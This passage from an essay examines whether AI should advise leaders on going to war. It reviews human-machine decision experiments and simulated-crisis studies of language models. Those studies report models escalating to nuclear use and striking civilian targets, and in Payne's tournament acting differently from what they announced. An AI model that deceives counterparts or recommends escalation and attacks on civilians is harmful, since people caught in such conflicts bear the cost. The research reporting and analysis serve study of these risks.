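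In Foreign Affairs, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie imagine that machines might avoid war through "carefully divided transfers of territory". They also suggest that people may accept a machine as a third party, the way they accept a mediator in a bitter divorce.

The argument has limits, some of which Fearon himself pointed out. Governments hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, so each would give the machine different secrets and receive a different forecast. A country may also refuse a fair bargain today because it expects its rival to grow stronger and then break it. The table leaves out the people who live in the territory.

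A cautious government might let the machine's forecast of defeat stop it from going to war, but never let a forecast of victory justify starting one. That rule would have been useful to Argentina before it invaded the Falklands in 1982. In February 2022, when most experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly, the same rule might have led the Ukrainian government to surrender.

The law professor Ashley Deeks proposes a more demanding standard in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a 2025 report from a project at the Australian National University. She argues that states should not replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Operators can apply this standard to identifying incoming missiles. There is no comparable record for decisions to begin a war, so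 by this standard the case for handing those decisions to machines remains unproved.

### Renic and the case for keeping machines out

Neil Renic, a military ethicist, begins with just war theory, a long tradition of argument about when force is right. He chooses two of its principles that seem well suited to a computer because both seem to call for a percentage. The first holds that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, because a hopeless war kills people for nothing. The second requires leaders to consider the probability of escalation when they use limited force, such as a drone strike or a raid. Renic argues that a percentage would mislead in both cases.

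He objects partly to the answers a machine would give. It can compare tanks, budgets and geography, but victory also depends on luck, morale and the will to fight, which nobody knows how to measure. Wars also differ so much that a pattern drawn from some may not apply to another.

His deeper worry is that leaders who use such systems will come to treat war as an engineering problem and stop asking what a just peace would be and how much should be sacrificed for it. He wants them to have a "tragic sensibility", by which he means accepting that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent and great ambitions are dangerous. A leader with this attitude knows that military force cannot remedy some injustices.

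Vietnam is one of Renic's two main examples. American officials believed that the enemy and the war would follow a formula, and they underestimated how long the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong would endure. Renic thinks no technology could have saved them, and that they needed a less grandiose aim for the region and more concern for the rights and dignity of the Vietnamese.

Renic's other example is Libya. NATO won the war it had planned there in 2011, but some years later journalists found people selling migrants as slaves. NATO would have done better to ask beforehand what kind of country Libya would be after Gaddafi.

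These are good examples of asking the wrong question, but Johnson and NATO's leaders narrowed their aims without AI, so the cases cannot show that AI would make leaders do this more often. Renic also seems to have in mind a system that produces probabilities, but an official today can ask a language model what might happen in Libya five years after the regime falls, and a competent answer would mention Iraq after 2003.

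Renic would probably reply that leaders could ask such questions, but that the technology makes them less likely to. He worries about "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing. Goalkeepers show it when they dive for a penalty even though they might do better to stand still. If software constantly offers targets and options, waiting may feel like negligence. He cites reports that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI system that marked people as targets in Gaza, often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. He concedes that choosing targets is not a perfect parallel to deciding on war.

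Tragic wisdom has its own dangers. A leader who dwells on the limits of foresight may fail to stop a massacre, as the world's governments did in Rwanda in 1994. Talk of tragedy can also become an excuse for preventable outcomes. Renic has written about this problem elsewhere with Benoît Pelopidas.

Renic expects governments to adopt these systems, so he proposes ways to limit the damage rather than calling for a ban. He says governments should leave people enough time in the process to argue, and should test for the points at which users stop thinking morally or lose the ability to intervene.

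A stricter position would keep machines out of any decision to use force. The best argument for it is that a leader cannot forget a recommendation once she has read it. If she agrees with it, nobody can tell whether she judged for herself. If she rejects it and the decision goes badly, her opponents will ask why she ignored the computer, and she knows this in advance. Refusing to read the recommendation protects her independence, while intending to judge for herself may not be enough.

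It is hard to define what keeping AI "out" would mean. Erskine and Miller point out that intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse information, so a leader who bans it from the cabinet room will still read briefings that it helped to produce. A workable rule would have to specify which steps machines may perform. For example, it could allow them to translate intercepted messages and list past boardings but forbid them to recommend an attack. Even then, the government would give up any improvement in judgement that the recommendations might have brought, while a rival might still use them.

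### Four complications

The Australian National University project, led by Toni Erskine and funded by Australia's Department of Defence, brought together specialists in law, computing, psychology and other fields from 2022 to 2025. It organised its work around four "complications" that AI may bring to decisions about war.

| Complication | How it might affect the prime minister and the ship |
|---|---|
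| AI displaces human judgement, with effects on deterrence and unintended escalation | The flag state cannot tell whether a threat comes from her or from her software |
| Automation bias makes people less likely to use and maintain their own expertise | Her staff accept the cargo score and forget how to read a manifest |
| Nobody can see how the system reached its result, which weakens the decision's legitimacy | She cannot explain the boarding to parliament or to the flag state |
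| AI changes organisations and chains of command, for better or worse | The forecast reaches her without passing the analyst who would have questioned it |

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes offer the most hopeful reply to the concern that AI will displace human judgement. They want leaders in a nuclear crisis to consider that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. They argue that AI could help by finding patterns in an opponent's behaviour that analysts miss. Such a system might have helped NATO see how its 1983 Able Archer exercise looked from Moscow. But Wheeler and Holmes rely on thought experiments about Able Archer and the Cuban missile crisis, so they show only that AI could be used this way. The Soviet Union's own system, RYAN, encouraged its users to assume hostile intent instead. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that relying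 too much on AI could weaken the personal trust between leaders that often ends a crisis.

Experiments can address part of the worry about automation bias. Loss of expertise is harder to study because it may take years and become visible only when the system fails. One reply is that leaders get almost no practice at deciding on war anyway, and simulations with AI opponents could give them some. The simulations would help only if leaders had to make their own decision before seeing the machine's.

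Secrecy already weakens the legitimacy of decisions about war, since governments often act on intelligence they cannot publish. The British and American case for invading Iraq in 2003 depended on such intelligence, and much of it was wrong. But investigators could later question the people who wrote the assessments and read their drafts. If a language model had written an assessment, they could recover the prompt and the answer but might still not learn why the model gave that answer. Deeks suggests that defence ministries write contracts that give them clear information about a system's data, training and limits. In her view, a state that uses force because of an AI error has probably broken international law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, and a government that never examined the system would find that hard to prove.

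The effect on organisations could be good or bad, and the project's wording allows for either. In 1967 American headquarters in Saigon kept honest estimates of enemy strength from reaching Washington. A system that sent the raw figures directly to the president would have made that harder. But many of the figures from Vietnam were false, and the system would also have bypassed the people who knew which ones.

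## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Someone who knows which figures are false can improve on a system that accepts them all. Long before governments had AI, psychologists measured how often experts do better than a system by studying decisions that people make hundreds of times and whose outcomes later become known.

### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of predicting what a person will do. In the clinical method, an expert studies the case and makes a judgement. In the statistical method, a clerk puts a few facts into a formula derived from past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

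In a study at the University of Minnesota, Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of a formula. The counsellors had interviewed the students and read their files. The formula used only each student's high school rank and aptitude test score, and its predictions were at least as accurate as the counsellors'.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula was clearly better in a little under half of the studies and about equal in most of the rest. The experts were clearly better in only eight, where they usually had more information than the formula used.

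One advantage of formulas is that they produce the same answer when given the same facts twice, which a tired expert may not. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas, which gave every fact equal weight, often beat experts.

A formula needs many similar past cases with clear outcomes, facts that someone can record as numbers, and a world that keeps working the same way. It also fails when it leaves out an important fact. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl warned that experts too often think they have found such an exception, and overrule the formula for reasons that turn out not to matter.

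Simple rules also made more accurate forecasts than the political experts in Tetlock's study. Yet leaders have an unusually good excuse for overruling a formula. Almost every international crisis has something unique about it, so a prime minister who wants a reason to make an exception will find one.

### How good must a leader be at overruling?

Imagine that a prime minister and a machine each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ship carries weapons parts. She is right on 70 and the machine on 80. Their errors are independent, meaning she is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the machine gets wrong.

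| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Leader wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

She and the machine agree on 62 of the 100 questions and are right on 56 of those. She has no reason to change an answer they agree on, so her choices matter only for the other 38. The machine is right on 24 of these and she is right on 14.

If she picks the right side in a share *q* of the disagreements, the pair gets 56 + 38*q* questions right. The pair beats the machine's 80 only if *q* is more than (80 − 56)/38, or about 63%.

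If she always followed the machine, she would score 63%. Tossing a coin to choose between their answers would give the pair 75 right answers, which is better than she does alone but worse than the machine. If she always chose correctly between the two answers, the pair would get 94. To get above 80, she needs some clue about which of them is wrong, such as a fact the machine lacks or a record of it failing on similar questions.

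In practice, a leader and her machine often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same intelligence, so a forged manifest can fool both. The next table keeps her score at 70 and the machine's at 80, but increases the number of questions that both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Share she must settle correctly | Best possible score | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
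| 6 | 38 | More than 63% | 94 | 90% |
| 15 | 20 | More than 75% | 85 | 81% |
| 20 | 10 | Cannot beat the machine | 80 | 78% |

In the last row she is wrong whenever the machine is, so overruling it can only do harm. Their agreement also becomes less informative. With 15 shared mistakes, an answer they agree on is right 81% of the time, hardly more often than the machine's answers in general.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites a study in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, partly because the radiologists were overconfident and treated overlapping evidence as if it were independent.

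The more accurate the machine, the larger the share of disagreements a leader must settle correctly to improve on it. If the machine is right 95% of the time and the errors are again independent, she must settle 89% correctly. This quantifies the objection to Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie's partnership that a leader has fewer grounds for overruling a better machine. People also check better machines less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people follow bad advice more often when a system has been consistently accurate than when its accuracy has varied.

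### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

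The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
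| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The earlier calculation, which assumes that the person's and the AI's errors were independent, fits this idea. When only the person or only the AI would have judged a hotel review correctly, people working with the AI chose the right answer about 60% of the time, and they needed 69% to beat the AI. With the birds, they managed about 86% and needed only 61% to beat their unaided score.

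Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026) therefore built a system of AI agents that finds and reads new studies of generative AI, which includes language models, and updates the results. By 26 October 2026 the system had included 420 papers.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
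| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The negative figure for 2026 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. It may also be a little too pessimistic, because choosing the better performer after seeing the scores favours whichever had good luck. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. But the two reviews found the same pattern despite having almost no studies in common.

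If a government is free to let the machine decide, as it might be when sorting cargo records, adding a person may make the results worse than if the machine worked alone. If the law requires a person to decide, that person usually does better with the machine's advice than without it.

How people and AI share the work may also matter. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, as leaders usually do with advice. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In the 2026 review, pairs that divided the work did better than those that did not, although these studies may have differed in other ways. For the cargo ship, software might trace the owners and past port calls while diplomats judge how the flag state will react.

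### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Few experiments involve people with real power over others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large city in the eastern United States who decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at home. By law, the judges must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores these risks from facts such as age and past convictions, then recommends release or detention, but the judges often override its recommendation.

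It is hard to measure whether the overrides help, partly because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use lenient judges' records to estimate how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

Second, a judge may override the algorithm because she is more willing to take risks, not because she predicts differently. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if she had instead released the 80% the algorithm rated safest.

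By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. But the better judges used information the algorithm lacked to find real exceptions to its predictions, while the weaker ones saw exceptions that did not exist. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court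 records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little.

The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it. Leaders make a similar mistake when they apply the lesson of one disaster to an unrelated crisis.

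The comparison at equal release rates separates predictions from values, which makes it useful for thinking about statecraft. A prime minister who accepts the machine's forecast but refuses to risk the sailors' lives is like a judge who prefers a different release rate, which would not be an error by the study's measure. If she refuses because she thinks the forecast is wrong, she is relying on her own prediction over the machine's, and most of the judges did badly at that.

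The prime minister may still be right, because leaders sometimes have better private information than judges do. The flag state's president might have told her by phone that he would not retaliate. But most of the judges had not learned when to trust themselves, even though they had one legal goal and a steady supply of cases. A prime minister decides on very few boardings, so she has less chance to learn.

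### Advice and blame

People also accept or reject advice because of how the decision will look. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to normal, and released defendants got into trouble about as often as before. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common, perhaps because judges could expect less blame if something went wrong.

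Being watched can also make people use a machine less. Almog paid 220 people to identify blurred images with help from an AI. He told half of them that, in a short video call afterwards, he would compare their use of the AI with the average. Only accuracy affected their pay, but those he told were 4.5 percentage points less likely than the others to change their answers to match the AI's, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They apparently did not want a stranger to think they had relied on the machine.

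A prime minister faces pressure both to follow and to reject a machine's advice, for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. She may follow a recommendation so that she can cite it in parliament, or reject one to show that she is in charge.

Almog contrasts these results with a study of child protection workers, who did make better decisions with an algorithm. Their managers encouraged them to consult it openly in team meetings. The workers also knew that the algorithm had data on the family's background but not the details of the telephone call reporting a concern, so they knew what they could add. The study cannot show which of these conditions led to the better decisions.

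### Identifying aircraft with advice

The largest experiment on machine advice in a military setting used ordinary members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each round went as follows:

1. The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the shape of its wings and tail. Some of these features were hidden.
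2. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.
3. The participant kept or changed the first answer.

The researchers also asked about each person's knowledge and experience of AI. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

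The curve is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. It counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the people with the most background may simply have been more stubborn. There were also few people at the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

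| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which they followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rounds in which they rejected right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The second and third rows cover only the easier rounds, and each percentage is a share of all the rounds counted, whether the advice was good or bad. The last row covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

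The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. Across human and AI advisers, they changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had extensive testing and in 4.6% when it did not. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

The figures for rejecting good advice are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets, each with five easy rounds and AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 519 rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the paper counts 516. The 44.4% therefore seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and there was nothing to change. The similarity between the two groups may be weak evidence about algorithm aversion.

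The result for bad advice is more believable, but its cause is unclear. The public's practice score of 52% is about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but they did not test this. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

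Even if training made the cadets better at this task, the experiment is weak evidence about presidents. A cadet could check the aircraft against a guide, but there is no guide to what a foreign leader will do next. Horowitz and Kahn chose members of the public as subjects partly because the people who identify aircraft are fairly junior personnel, not people in the White House. The cadets were about 22 years old, had a few seconds for each answer and would kill nobody if they were wrong. A president is usually much older, has advisers who argue and a reputation to protect, and may strongly want a particular answer. The advice may also be three persuasive pages rather than a single word such as "hostile".

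The design also did not test for errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Omissions, such as an option missing from a briefing, may be the greater danger for a president.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments use questions closer to those a leader faces, such as whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold. Entrants' forecasts are then checked against what happens. The best human entrants are known as superforecasters, a term from Tetlock's later research.

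Until recently, professional forecasters were well ahead of AI systems. They outscored AI in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

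AI systems have since caught up. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's running test. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, so a small country and its rivals could all afford such a forecaster.

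Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the July comparison. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone, and updated them little, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The AI systems could also see prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and one older model's forecasts matched those prices almost exactly. The Metaculus Cup partly answers the first objection because people and machines competed there at the same time, although the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world.

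The objection about copying matters more to governments. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they were given, and neither had the superforecasters. A prime minister planning a secret boarding has no market price to consult, because nobody outside the government knows about the plan.

She also needs to know what will happen if she boards the ship and what will happen if she does not, but tournament questions are mostly unconditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

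A good conditional forecast can still mislead. Navies may board ships mainly when relations are already bad, which is also when countries retaliate more. Boardings would then predict retaliation even if they did not cause it. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real crisis.

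Forecasters are also weak at predicting sudden breaks with the past. They usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. In the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. A single miss proves little, but Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. A war between two countries long at peace would also be a break with the past.

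Machines can still do plenty of useful work despite these limits. Mantic, a forecasting company, has already done some for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with another such company writes that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He expects that working out how to use accurate forecasts will be harder than producing them.

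### Losing the skill to disagree

The experiments on pairs mostly measure one session. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results do not show what happens to people's skills over time. If years of relying on a machine that is right 80% of the time reduced the prime minister's own accuracy from 70% to 60%, she would have to settle 73% of their disagreements correctly, instead of 63%, to improve on the machine's accuracy. She would probably also be worse at knowing when to overrule it.

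Medicine provides some direct evidence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain part of the fall.

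Judgement may fade faster than manual skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and noticing when an instrument had failed. Those tasks are closer than manual control to what an official does when reviewing a machine's advice.

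People who use AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

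Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models could weaken a broader range of skills than earlier tools did. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic, but that is a narrow skill, and calculators almost never make mistakes. Language models do make mistakes, and people who use them for reasoning and writing may lose the skills they need to notice those mistakes. The argument is plausible, but no long-term experiment has tested it on diplomats or intelligence analysts.

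In government, the loss would probably begin with junior staff. An analyst learns to doubt a manifest by reading hundreds of them, most of them accurate and routine, and a ministry would give those documents to a machine first.

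## What language models recommend in simulated crises

If officials become worse at judging a machine's advice, more depends on what the machine tends to recommend. Researchers study this by simulating crises. Some have a language model play a country's leader over many turns, while others describe a situation once and have the model choose a response from a list. Most measure escalation, meaning steps that make a conflict more intense or dangerous.

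### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model control eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran the simulation with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and all five escalated, even in games that began without a conflict. The countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training to give answers that people rate highly.

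In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and put the same questions to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their answers changed a great deal when the scenario changed. The models also failed to imitate different kinds of people. Telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their answers.

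Developers have since replaced every model in both studies.

### Advice that changes with the country and the list of options

Repeating a long game for every new model is slow, so the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI built a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios. In one, Country A rejects an old border treaty with Country B and must either accept the border or rush troops into the disputed area. The researchers inserted the names of real countries, which produced 66,473 questions for seven models.

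The models differed most on the use of force. Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended it most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least often. The larger Llama model recommended force much less often than the smaller one, although both came from the same developer. A government therefore cannot infer how a model will behave from who developed it.

The list of options also affected the recommendations. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between force and no force, it recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. When the researchers added the option of threatening force, it mostly chose that. Whoever lists the options when a prime minister consults a model can influence its recommendation in the same way.

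Three models advised the United States and Britain to use force in more than half of the two-option questions, but no model advised China, India or Russia to use force that often. Jensen and colleagues suspect that the training data associates different behaviour with different kinds of government, but they could not test this. They asked every question in English.

Models also differ in how often they attack civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked civilian targets, but Llama ordered about 3.5 such strikes per conflict and Gemini about 0.9. Drinkall also gave each possible strike an estimated number of civilian casualties. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 early in a conflict to 27.7 late in it.

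### Simple changes that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could make a model less likely to escalate. They reran the version of Rivera's wargame that begins without a conflict, using a small model, Mistral-7B. One method was to lower the temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable next word. The other was to add a few dozen words to the instructions.

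| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.4 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.3 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | 5.9 | 8% |
| Have the model first weigh its goals against the risks | 4.6 | 28% |
| Have the model first consider ways to de-escalate | 2.8 | 57% |

With the last instruction, the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Giving the model facts about escalation did much less to reduce escalation than having it write its own thoughts about avoiding it. Under the two best methods, the scores still rose over the 14 days, but they ended about 40% lower than they otherwise would have.

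Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Ten runs per setting on one small model are not enough to support that conclusion. A low temperature makes a model repeat its most probable answer, which helps only if that answer is calm. The score also doesn't measure whether the countries protected their interests, so a country that surrendered on the first day would get a very good score. And if one sentence about de-escalation can halve the score, an official who wants a tough recommendation can probably get one just as easily.

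### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed of these games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had the better nuclear forces and the other the larger army. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

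1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced what it intended to do, and separately chose what it would actually do. The two did not have to match.
4. Both actions took effect at the same time, and the side that had escalated further gained territory.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The game ended if one side gained a large enough lead in territory. Payne also built in accidents. Once a player reached the nuclear options, its action had a 5% to 15% chance each turn of turning into something more extreme, and only that player was told it was an accident.

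| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of a nuclear strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

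Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. In the middle of the escalation scale, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. Gemini was unpredictable at every level and described this as a tool.

GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. Without one, it said it would show restraint, did so, and lost every game against a rival. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. In one game, the side that held more territory after 15 turns would win all of a region's mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover, and won with a limited nuclear strike.

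The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne did not vary the deadline on its own. One story included a warning that hesitation meant annihilation, and another included a statement that all options must be considered. Such language would make almost any player more aggressive, but the mining story contained none. Payne also reports that in earlier rounds, when he did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even in the story about annihilation. The deadline therefore probably affected its choices.

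At least one side reached the level of a nuclear strike in 95% of the games. That figure may slightly overstate actual use, because it counts every action ranked at or above a limited strike, including two that only threaten to destroy cities. Accidents may also have pushed some players to that level. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident escalated to full nuclear war. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered several smaller nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

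After one side made a nuclear move at any level, including threats and strikes, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

No model chose any of the eight forms of accommodation or withdrawal, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules of his game explain much of it. Territory went to whoever escalated further, so a player that made a concession lost some, and several briefings warned that backing down would bring more challenges or drive away the country's allies. The game also treated one side's gain as the other's loss, so it had no way to reward a trade that both sides could accept, like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev made to end the Cuban missile crisis.

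Payne did not have people play the same game, and other evidence on how willing people are to use nuclear weapons is mixed. The political scientist Reid Pauly found that officials and experts in American Cold War wargames were usually reluctant to use them. But Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that most Americans they surveyed would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved the lives of American soldiers.

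### 380,000 answers on nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by the CSIS and Scale AI team, tested eight models with single questions based on 151 scenarios. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis. The rest concerned arms control, other countries' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each model each prompt five times and collected 380,560 answers.

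In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, compared with the 40% expected from random choice. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

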